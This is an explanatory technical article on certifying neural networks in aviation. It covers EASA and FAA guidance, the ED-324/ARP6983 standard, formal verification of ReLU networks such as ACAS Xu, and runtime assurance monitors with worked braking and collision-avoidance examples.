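EASA released a draft of the next concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts (EASA, 2026). According to mefby, EASA admits in the draft that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system and aims instead to keep the uncertainty within limits. The draft would let an applicant lower the required assurance level by one if the system demonstrably made flying safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failure conditions.

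This last idea departs from the usual practice of judging a system by what happens when it fails. It has some merit, because a network that detects obstacles other systems miss may prevent accidents even if it is sometimes wrong. But an applicant would have to estimate the accidents prevented before the system had much service experience, and would have an incentive to overestimate them. A concept paper is guidance, and EASA may change or drop this provision.

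### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

Neither authority wants to maintain its own detailed standard. In 2019, EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, set up a joint committee to write a shared one. EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. The standard treats a network and the processing of its data as a single unit, called the machine learning constituent. It covers the first V of the W and the step from the trained model to the implementation. DO-178C still applies to the resulting software.

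SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the first release of the standard, which covers only supervised learning that stops before deployment and only software at levels C and D. A team still begins with a functional hazard assessment and cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B. The release also excludes information security and human factors. The committee plans a second release with more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

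The standard is not out yet. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming at the time to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE still lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the working group next meets on 7 December.

### The FAA and issue papers

The FAA has started with individual products and plans to standardise later. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which developers train and then freeze, from learning AI, which continues to adapt in operation. The agency will concentrate its first approvals on learned AI. It wants applicants to begin with narrow functions whose failure would do little harm, and to use existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate.

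Where existing methods are inadequate, the FAA and the applicant agree on a new one in an issue paper, a document that records how one project will handle a novel certification question. This lets a project go ahead without waiting for a standard, but other companies may not know in advance what the FAA will accept. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that the authorities publish more detailed papers on common uses.

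The FAA also thinks ED-324/ARP6983 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished model. It expects applicants to write requirements for measurable characteristics of each model and then show that the deployed system meets them. For the fuel network, these would include how closely its estimates match the measured data, its expected error on new inputs, the statistical confidence in its estimates, and how much they change when an input changes slightly. The data must also cover all valid inputs.

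At low assurance levels, the FAA's approach is practical because a team can collect 300,000 samples. At the highest levels, a team would need billions of independent, representative samples, the same obstacle it would face in measuring the failure rate of conventional software.

The documents now stand as follows.

| Document | Status | Learning in service | Limit on criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
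| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, published in 2024 | Excluded | No level A or B |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, open for comment until February 2026 | Excluded | Reportedly no catastrophic failures |
| ED-324/ARP6983, first release | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Excluded | Levels C and D only |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy, published in 2024 | Left for later | No fixed limit, but low levels first |

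### The Collins cruise-level function

The FAA's best-documented case is Recommended Cruise Level, a function Collins Aerospace developed to suggest the best altitude to pilots. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The pilots decide whether to follow the suggestion. The function is at level D, and a poor suggestion would probably waste some fuel.

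Collins chose the function because the stakes were low, so that the company and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. It first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's structure, purpose and operational design domain. The paper also explained where the training data came from, how Collins prepared them, and which tools and settings it used for training. It included test results to show that the network met its accuracy and reliability requirements.

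The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance with the airworthiness regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q, which applies to equipment under several technical standard orders. The FAA did not relax any requirement because the network was only one component of a larger program.

Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes Ford, who described the project for Collins, as saying "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance." Ford thinks engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. By contrast, the FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page about its work on machine learning, says that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

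Ford's position is easier to defend at level D than at higher levels, because a level D project can skip most of the steps that don't work for a neural network. Cofer, who also works at Collins, described software at this level as a "black box" and suggested adding only a few items, such as the operational design domain, the data sets and the basic structure of the network. The cruise-level case therefore shows that the FAA will accept a frozen network in principle, but leaves largely open what the agency would require at level C, where structural coverage begins to apply.

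The function's simple domain was also an advantage. Suppose it had three inputs with 1,000 possible values each. Checking all billion combinations against the conventional algorithm, at a million a second, would take about 17 minutes. The same test of the fuel network's six inputs would take more than 30,000 years. Cofer also suggests rounding each input to a value in the training data, so that the network never receives an input between the examples. The aircraft would still need only the small network, while the slow algorithm and the huge table of answers stayed on the ground.

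Cofer therefore proposed allowing simple networks at every level up to A, provided developers could justify the absence of unintended behaviour by proof or very dense testing. EASA and the joint committee instead set limits by criticality, regardless of the network's size. Their rule is easier to apply and protects against mistakes in methods that are still new. But it treats a network with three inputs, which engineers can test completely, the same as a vision system with millions of weights. Cofer's approach better fits the difficulty of verification.

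### Approvals so far

An issue paper settles how an applicant will show compliance and does not itself approve a product. EASA reported in its 2023 roadmap that it had likewise applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. In October 2024, Guillaume Soudain, the head of EASA's AI programme, said that its framework made it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

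It is not clear that any neural network has been certified for use in aviation. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA listed its guidance, proposals and research on AI but named no approved product. It described AI as "already being explored" for assistance to aircrew. EASA may have left out an approval because the paper was about policy, but a first certified neural network would have been an obvious example.

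## Proving properties of a trained neural network

Cofer's proposal for simple networks depends on proof when a network has too many inputs to test densely, as the fuel network does. An engineer specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and a tool tries to prove that every input in the set produces an output that meets the condition.

For the fuel network, engineers might try to prove that the estimate never exceeds the tank's capacity within the operational design domain, or that a probe reading one millimetre too high never changes the estimate by more than 5 kilograms. They cannot prove in this way that the estimate is within 100 kilograms of the true mass, since the proof would need a formula for the true mass. They trained a network because they did not have that formula.

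### Two cases for every unit

The fuel network's neurons use the tanh curve, but much of the research concerns a simpler neuron, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It calculates a weighted sum *s* of its inputs, then outputs max(0, *s*). The unit is on when *s* is positive, passing *s* along unchanged, and off when *s* is negative, outputting zero.

If engineers knew which units were on, the network would reduce to one linear formula, and linear programming, a standard technique, would quickly find its largest value. But different inputs turn on different units, so each unit creates two cases.

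Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 3. The method that needs the least computation is the interval analysis that abstract interpreters use on ordinary programs. Both sums lie in [−2, 2], so each ReLU outputs a value in [0, 2], and *y* lies in [0, 4]. The proof fails because this upper limit is above 3. But *y* cannot reach 4, because the first sum is 2 only when x₂ is 1, and the second only when x₂ is −1. Interval analysis misses this because it does not track that both sums use the same x₂.

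A linear relaxation keeps this connection. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that never falls below it. For *s* between −2 and 2, the line (s + 2)/2 rises from 0 to 2 and is never below max(0, s). Therefore

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

which proves the claim. The two x₂ terms cancel.

The third method considers every combination of on and off separately, and finds the exact maximum, 2.

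| First unit | Second unit | Formula for *y* | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

### Branch and bound

The number of cases can double with each unit, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most modern tools therefore use branch and bound, which tries a relaxation first and splits a unit into its two cases only when the relaxation is too loose.

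The relaxation alone could not prove that *y* never exceeds 2.5, because its upper bound on *y* is 3, so the tool would need to take further steps.

| Step | Part examined | Upper bound on *y* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All inputs | 3 | Split the first unit |
| 2 | First unit off | 2 | Proved |
| 3 | First unit on | 3 | Split the second unit |
| 4 | First on, second off | 2 | Proved |
| 5 | Both on | 2 | Proved |

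When the first unit is off, the tool does not need to split the second, so it finishes with three cases rather than four. In a large network, avoiding one split early can eliminate a huge number of cases. Bounds also show that many units are always on or always off, so the tool does not need to split them at all. For example, if a unit's sum always lies in [0.5, 3], the unit is always on.

One counterexample is enough to disprove a claim. For example, setting x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 gives *y* = 2, which disproves the claim that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Many tools therefore search for counterexamples before they attempt a proof. Some tools also handle curves such as tanh by drawing straight lines above and below the curve and splitting its range when the lines are too far apart.

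### Proofs about a collision-avoidance system

Researchers first proved properties of a realistic aviation network in 2017, using networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, note that the latest version of one widely known flight management computer has only 512 megabytes of memory. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

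In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to check these networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Developers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a wrong answer between the tested points.

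Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It starts with values that may break the ReLU rule, such as a unit whose sum is 0 but whose output is 0.5, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing that unit five times. Its developers tried it on ten properties.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
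| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | Proved | 11 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
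| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in other regions | 1 for each | Proved | 83 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The networks violated property 2 because they tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The team later decided that this behavior was acceptable, so the specification was wrong and the networks did not need to change.

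The best general-purpose solver solved three of eight simpler problems within four hours, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. For property 8, Reluplex never had more than 69 splits active at once, out of a possible 300.

The team also tested local robustness, meaning that the advice stays the same when the inputs change slightly. At one of five test points, Reluplex found that a change of 0.05 in the scaled inputs could alter the advice, but proved that a change of 0.025 could not. Larger changes took much longer to check. At another point, the proof took 6 seconds for changes up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes up to 0.1.

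### Why some networks will stay hard

Reluplex avoided almost all of the 2³⁰⁰ cases, but no known method runs in polynomial time on every network, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed input quickly by running the network on it, but finding one that leads to a forbidden output may take very long. A polynomial-time method for this problem would also provide one for every other problem whose answers can be checked in polynomial time.

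The proof of this result uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, such as "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) gives 1 when at least one value is true and 0 when none is. A network can calculate this for each of *n* clauses and add the results. Its output reaches *n* exactly when all the clauses are true, so a tool that can determine whether the output reaches *n* can also solve 3-SAT.

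This argument has a gap, because a network also accepts fractions. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the formula gives 1 although neither is true. Katz and colleagues added units to exclude such values, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in this part of the original proof. They also found that nobody had shown that the input to be checked could be written with a reasonable number of digits. They repaired both parts and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one layer of ReLUs and a single output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. If the fuel network had eight ReLUs instead of its tanh neurons, a tool would have to solve at most 256 linear programs.

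In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables *n*. Such a running time can still grow faster than any polynomial, as 2^√n does. Network verification is still NP-complete, and the refutation only removes one argument that it must take exponential time in the worst case.

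The refutation does not make today's tools faster either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### What the tools can do now

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and tools have improved greatly on the networks that engineers want to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare 13 tools on hardware of equal cost. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear relaxation with branch and bound. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

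Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, including property 7 and the four networks that Reluplex could not finish for property 1. α,β-CROWN solved many of the problems in about two seconds each. The table shows its results on some of them.

| Problem | Parameters in the network | Inputs | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
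| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft equipment | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 100% |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 89% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |
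| VGGNet-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every query about the largest network, but some of those queries allowed only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most units fixed. The vision transformers are much smaller, but they use more complicated operations than ReLUs, and the people who proposed them had already removed the easy queries. The percentages therefore depend on the choice of queries as well as on the tools.

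Retraining a network invalidates every proof about it, but engineers can rerun the tool on the same list of properties. At two seconds each, 186 queries would take about six minutes. This makes updates to a frozen network much easier to check, but rerunning the queries would be far too slow for a controller that adjusts itself ten times a second.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A certification authority would also care about wrong answers, because DO-333 accepts only sound analyses. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote counterexamples. The winner did so once, on a set of problems designed to expose unsound tools.

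Some false claims of proof may go unnoticed, because the competition's organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, while no other tool reported more than 123. The people who proposed these questions had already removed most of those with counterexamples. ACT may have a better method for such networks, or it may be wrong about some of the questions. It gave ten wrong or incomplete answers elsewhere in the competition.

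Developers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the tool in second place, in two months with Claude Code. It answered 3,108 questions without a penalty. An aircraft maker that wanted to use such a tool would have to justify the soundness of code written by an AI agent. Certificates could help, as they could with model checkers. Ladner and colleagues list proof certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require them.

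### Two studies from the aviation industry

The equipment-life networks in the table come from Collins Aerospace. They estimate how much longer a part such as a bearing or a hydraulic pump will last, using sensor readings from several successive moments. An airline could then replace the part when needed instead of at fixed intervals. Collins also used this application in a joint study with EASA, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), published in April 2023. The study examined which of EASA's learning assurance objectives formal methods could help to meet.

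Cofer lists stability, robustness and monotonicity among the properties that the study examined. To check robustness in the versions that Collins submitted to the competition, the tool changes between 2 and 16 of the inputs by 5% to 40% and checks that the estimate does not move too far. For monotonicity, it shifts readings in one direction and checks that the estimate moves in the right direction. For instance, more vibration in a bearing should never lengthen its predicted life. A third kind of property requires the estimate to lie in a given range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges.

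Monotonicity is particularly useful because engineers can derive it from physics without knowing the correct estimate for any input. But Collins checked both monotonicity and robustness only around chosen points. The study also assessed how well the tools scale, and used statistical methods rather than proofs to check data quality.

In the other study, also from 2023, Cofer and two co-authors analysed a Boeing network that plans manoeuvres to avoid other aircraft. They used Marabou, a later verifier by the developers of Reluplex, and confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder less than 2,750 metres away that is flying in the same direction. But they also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which the engineers had not intended.

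### No formula for a runway

In both studies, the inputs are physical quantities, such as a distance or a vibration level. Cofer calls perception a strong point of neural networks but also the hardest use to verify, because the networks are large and the requirements are difficult to write. An engineer can write "the intruder is less than 2,750 metres away" as a condition on one number, but no one can write "contains a runway" as a condition on pixels, because the runway may be wet, half in shadow or partly behind a cloud. A formula that recognised the runway in all these conditions could replace the network.

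Researchers usually prove local robustness. They take a photograph that a person has labelled "runway", allow every pixel to become slightly brighter or darker, and prove that the network's answer stays the same. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look almost identical. If each pixel may change by one brightness level out of 255, the proof doesn't cover the view from a camera that has moved slightly, because pixels along the runway's edge might change by 100 levels or more. A proof about one photograph may therefore not cover the next frame of the same video.

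Proving local robustness also does not show that the network's answer is right. If the network mistakes a taxiway for a runway, a proof may show that it makes the same mistake on every similar image. A network should not be robust everywhere either, since its answer has to change somewhere between images with a runway and images without one.

Training a network to make such proofs easier can reduce its accuracy. One network in the competition sorts small photographs into ten classes and gets 84% of the test images right. When each pixel may change by up to 2 levels, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer stays right for only 66% of the images. Developers trained another network of the same design to tolerate changes of up to 8 levels. It gets 57% of the images right, and α,β-CROWN could prove that its answer stays right for 35%.

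A better approach is to describe real-world changes. The MetaRoom problems allow small movements of a camera inside a room. The best tools answered 99 of 100, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

A more ambitious method uses a second network to generate the images. In one competition problem, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its designers trained a generator to produce the image that the camera would capture from a given position and heading, with two more numbers for variations in the surroundings. They then connected the generator to the controller, creating a combined network with only four inputs. This lets engineers state a requirement in terms of the aircraft's position, and nine tools answered all 60 questions about the network. However, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they do not apply to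 snowy days if it cannot produce images of snow.

### Rounding errors

Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the aircraft's computer rounds every result. Near 1,000, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart. Even if a proof shows that the score for "strong right" is always at least 0.00001 below the score for "clear of conflict", rounding could reverse their order and change the advice.

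The verifiers also round their calculations. Katz and colleagues used ordinary computer arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error regularly and restarted from the original equations if it exceeded one millionth, but admitted that this did not guarantee soundness. A few tools try to account for rounding errors. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition, say that it does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

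Rounding even makes the competition difficult to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample had to satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers recalculated its output with one fixed program. That program also rounds, so some borderline cases are still decided by convention.

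Engineers can allow for rounding by leaving a margin, as with the fuel network's 8 kilograms. If they can show that rounding changes *y* by at most 0.001, they can prove that the exact value never exceeds 2.999 and conclude that the computed value never exceeds 3. Airbus already uses Fluctuat to bound rounding errors in ordinary programs, but a large network performs many more operations, so a guaranteed bound may be too large to be useful.

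### From the network to the aircraft

Proving properties 3 and 4 of ACAS Xu shows that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. It does not show that an aircraft following the network's advice will miss the intruder, because that also depends on how quickly the aircraft turns and what the intruder does. In their advice to the FAA, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) treat robustness as a property of the model and require other evidence that the component containing it does not contribute to dangerous failures of the aircraft. They list formal methods as one of several kinds of evidence.

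Closed-loop verification goes some way towards closing this gap. It analyses the network together with equations for how the aircraft moves. Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway and corrects its distance from the centre line once a second. A verifier proves two properties of the network:

- Within 1 metre of the line, a correction moves the aircraft by at most 0.5 metres in either direction.
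- Between 1 and 2 metres from the line, a correction moves the aircraft back towards it by 0.2 to 0.6 metres.

An aircraft in the first zone is then at most 1.5 metres from the line a second later, and one in the second zone is between 0.4 and 1.8 metres from it. An aircraft that starts within 2 metres of the line is therefore within 2 metres after every correction, however long it taxis. The proof still holds if wind pushes the aircraft up to 0.2 metres sideways each second, but it fails if the wind can push it 0.3 metres, because the aircraft could then end up 2.1 metres from the line.

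The competition includes problems of this kind for simple control tasks with two to six variables. Each network combines a controller, the equations of motion and a function that marks out the safe region, and the tool has to show that the system never leaves that region. α,β-CROWN answered all 12 questions, with six proofs and six counterexamples. It also answered all 80 questions in another set, about the stability of a small four-rotor drone. In that set, the equations of motion are themselves a neural network that approximates the drone, so the proofs don't establish how closely the network matches the real drone.

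If engineers don't know a suitable safe region, a tool can calculate all the positions the aircraft could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. However, each estimate is slightly too wide, and the excess accumulates. If each step made the set of possible positions 10% too wide, the set would be about 117 times as wide as it should be after 50 steps.

Researchers have also proved closed-loop properties of collision-avoidance networks. Christensen and colleagues describe such proofs for two simplified, open-source systems based on early prototypes of ACAS X. A comparison of verification methods that they cite found no tool for this task that could both settle every question and handle large problems. In the simplified horizontal system, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, so a proof about it does not cover an intruder that speeds up.

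## Guarding an unverified component with a verified monitor

Closed-loop proofs have so far covered only small or simplified systems. Engineers can instead surround an unverified network with simpler software that they can prove correct, an approach called runtime assurance. The network controls the aircraft as long as the aircraft stays away from danger, and a monitor hands control to a simple backup when it does not. Runtime assurance is a practical form of Rushby's idea that part of the assurance should happen in flight. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it particularly for learned systems too complex to verify completely.

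### The parts of the design

Suppose a learned controller drives a baggage tractor around an airport and must not hit anything. The design has four components:

- **The unverified component** is the learned controller, which normally sets the speed.
- **The monitor** measures the tractor's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle.
- **The backup controller** applies the brakes fully and does nothing else.
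- **The switch** passes on the command of either the learned controller or the backup, but never both.

The design also depends on the recoverable set, which contains every combination of speed and distance from which the backup can still stop the tractor in time. A tractor moving at 10 m/s and 10 metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to act while the tractor is still in the recoverable set, before anything visibly goes wrong.

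### A braking example

At 10 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 2 m/s every second, the tractor stops in 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres. The monitor must act before an obstacle is that close, because detecting the problem and applying the brakes takes half a second, and in the worst case the learned controller accelerates at 1 m/s² during that time.

| Phase | Distance covered | Speed at the end |
|---|---|---|
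| Detection and actuation, 0.5 seconds | 5.1 m | 10.5 m/s |
| Braking at 2 m/s² | 27.6 m | 0 |
| Total | 32.7 m | |

The monitor must therefore switch at 32.7 metres plus the sensor error. If the sensor can read 2 metres too far, the monitor has to switch at a reading of 34.7 metres.

For a speed *v*, a delay *t*, an acceleration *a* and a braking rate *b*, the general formula is

D = vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b)

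The threshold rises quickly with speed, reaching about 115 metres at 20 m/s. It also depends on the braking rate. If a wet surface halves that rate and the monitor still switches at 32.7 metres, the tractor hits the obstacle at about 7.4 m/s.

### What has to be proved

Engineers must first prove that the switch happens in time. A monitor that checks the distance ten times a second may run just before the tractor crosses the threshold and not run again for a tenth of a second. This raises the worst-case delay to 0.6 seconds and the threshold to 34.3 metres, before allowing for sensor error.

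The only fact this proof uses about the learned controller is that it cannot accelerate the tractor at more than 1 m/s². That limit has to come from the motor or a verified limiter, because nobody has proved anything about what the controller learned.

The second proof must show that the backup keeps the tractor safe from every state in which the backup might take over. Let *d* be the distance to the obstacle. During braking, *d* falls at the tractor's speed *v*, and *v* falls at the braking rate *b*, so d − v²/(2b) stays constant. If this value is not negative when braking starts, it is not negative when the tractor stops. At that point *v* is zero and the value equals *d*, so the tractor stops without hitting the obstacle.

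The third proof shows that returning control to the learned controller does no harm. Suppose the tractor crosses the threshold at 10 m/s and the controller holds that speed during the half-second delay. The tractor then needs less room to stop than the worst case allows for. By the time it has slowed to 3.3 m/s, about 5.5 metres from the obstacle, its distance exceeds the threshold for its new speed. If the monitor returned control at this point, the controller might accelerate and the monitor brake again, in a cycle that repeats all the way to the obstacle. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the tractor to stop first, or by returning control only when the distance exceeds the threshold by a fixed margin.

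Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) at NASA proved the general argument in PVS, a theorem prover, treating the untrusted component as a black box. A system that fits their framework inherits its safety properties, as they demonstrated with automatic braking. In related work, Slagel and colleagues applied the framework to drone operations. They also proved how often the sensors must take readings for the switch to happen in time.

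### Simplex and ASTM F3269

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the design to the simplex architecture, a term Seto and others proposed in 1998. In 2001, Sha applied it to aerospace and summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity".

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the American standards body ASTM, sets requirements for using this approach in unmanned aircraft. In the standard, the unverified component is the "complex function" and the backup is the "recovery function". The standard also adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor and the backup use them. It might, for instance, reject a distance reading that jumps by 50 metres in a tenth of a second.

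The designer has to calculate which conditions the monitor covers and which the recovery functions cover. The aircraft may operate only where the two overlap, and the standard provides no assurance outside that overlap. If the tractor's sensor detects obstacles at up to 60 metres, the formula limits the tractor to about 14 m/s, even if its brakes would work at higher speeds.

Designers must also quantify every delay between sensing and completed recovery, and prevent harmful jolts when control switches from one controller to another. They may use several monitors and recovery functions, but then they need a rule for choosing between them. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) studies a neural network autopilot in formation flight, whose runtime assurance has to avoid collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. These requirements may conflict if the only way to avoid another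 aircraft is to leave the area.

Specialists disagree about how much to prove about the backup. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school requires extensive verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, while another assumes nothing about the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. Its system checks the backup's plans during operation, so the backup can be a neural network. For the tractor, the program would keep a checked stopping plan in reserve and let the learned controller act only if a new safe plan would still exist afterwards. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions among groups of F-16s despite occasional unsafe commands.

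Checking plans this way allows more capable backups, but the proof then depends on the program that predicts each plan's result. That program needs an accurate model of the aircraft and must finish its prediction before the next command is due.

### Monitored functions on real aircraft

The most established example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has installed on its F-16s. ASTM presents this kind of system as runtime assurance in which the pilot is the unassured component, since a pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness. The system takes over only when a collision with the ground is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

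*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by Collins on a taxiing problem that Boeing supplied. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the centre line, and a controller steered accordingly. Other programs estimated the same position by conventional methods.

| Source of the estimate | How it works | When the system uses it |
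|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity over time | Preferred |
| Conventional computer vision | Finds the painted line by its edges and pattern | If GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial sensors | Add up the measured acceleration over time | If neither of the others is available |

The system could order the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Halting is a poor default on a runway, where another aircraft may be about to land. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. Another monitor checked whether the current images resembled the training data, so that the aircraft could resume normal taxiing after a temporary problem. Collins used formal specifications to generate the logic that selects an estimate and chooses a response, along with a proof that the logic was correct.

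To test the design, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and then had to steer the aircraft at four in the afternoon, when shadows fall differently. Another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The team tested only a few faults of its own choosing, so the result supports the design but doesn't establish a failure rate.

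Collins and Boeing then moved to collision avoidance, with one aircraft acting as the intruder and another avoiding it. When an alert sounded, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a new route. The monitor predicted both aircraft's paths, checked whether each route would keep them far enough apart, and selected one. Cofer lists trials with various encounter angles, a moving storm and a deliberately faulty network. The monitor could catch a fault like the one Marabou found in a Boeing network without identifying its cause, because the predicted paths would show the aircraft coming too close.

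Other teams have flown similar designs. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of small drones whose safety functions ran independently of an unassured autopilot. These functions estimated risk during flight and could carry out a contingency plan automatically or through the pilot. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes drone tests of learned controllers intended for spacecraft.

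Machine learning has flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. Because the pilots were both monitor and backup, these flights provide evidence about the learned controller but little about automatic monitors.

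### Safety nets for collision-avoidance networks

A safety net is a guard that corrects individual wrong answers instead of handing over control. Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

As with ACAS Xu, the networks replace large lookup tables that hold the correct advice. The team trained the networks on every entry, then ran them on every entry. Wherever a network's advice differed from the table's, they stored the correct advice in a much smaller table. In operation, the program checks the small table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry there. In the table below, a MiB is about 1.05 million bytes.

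| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

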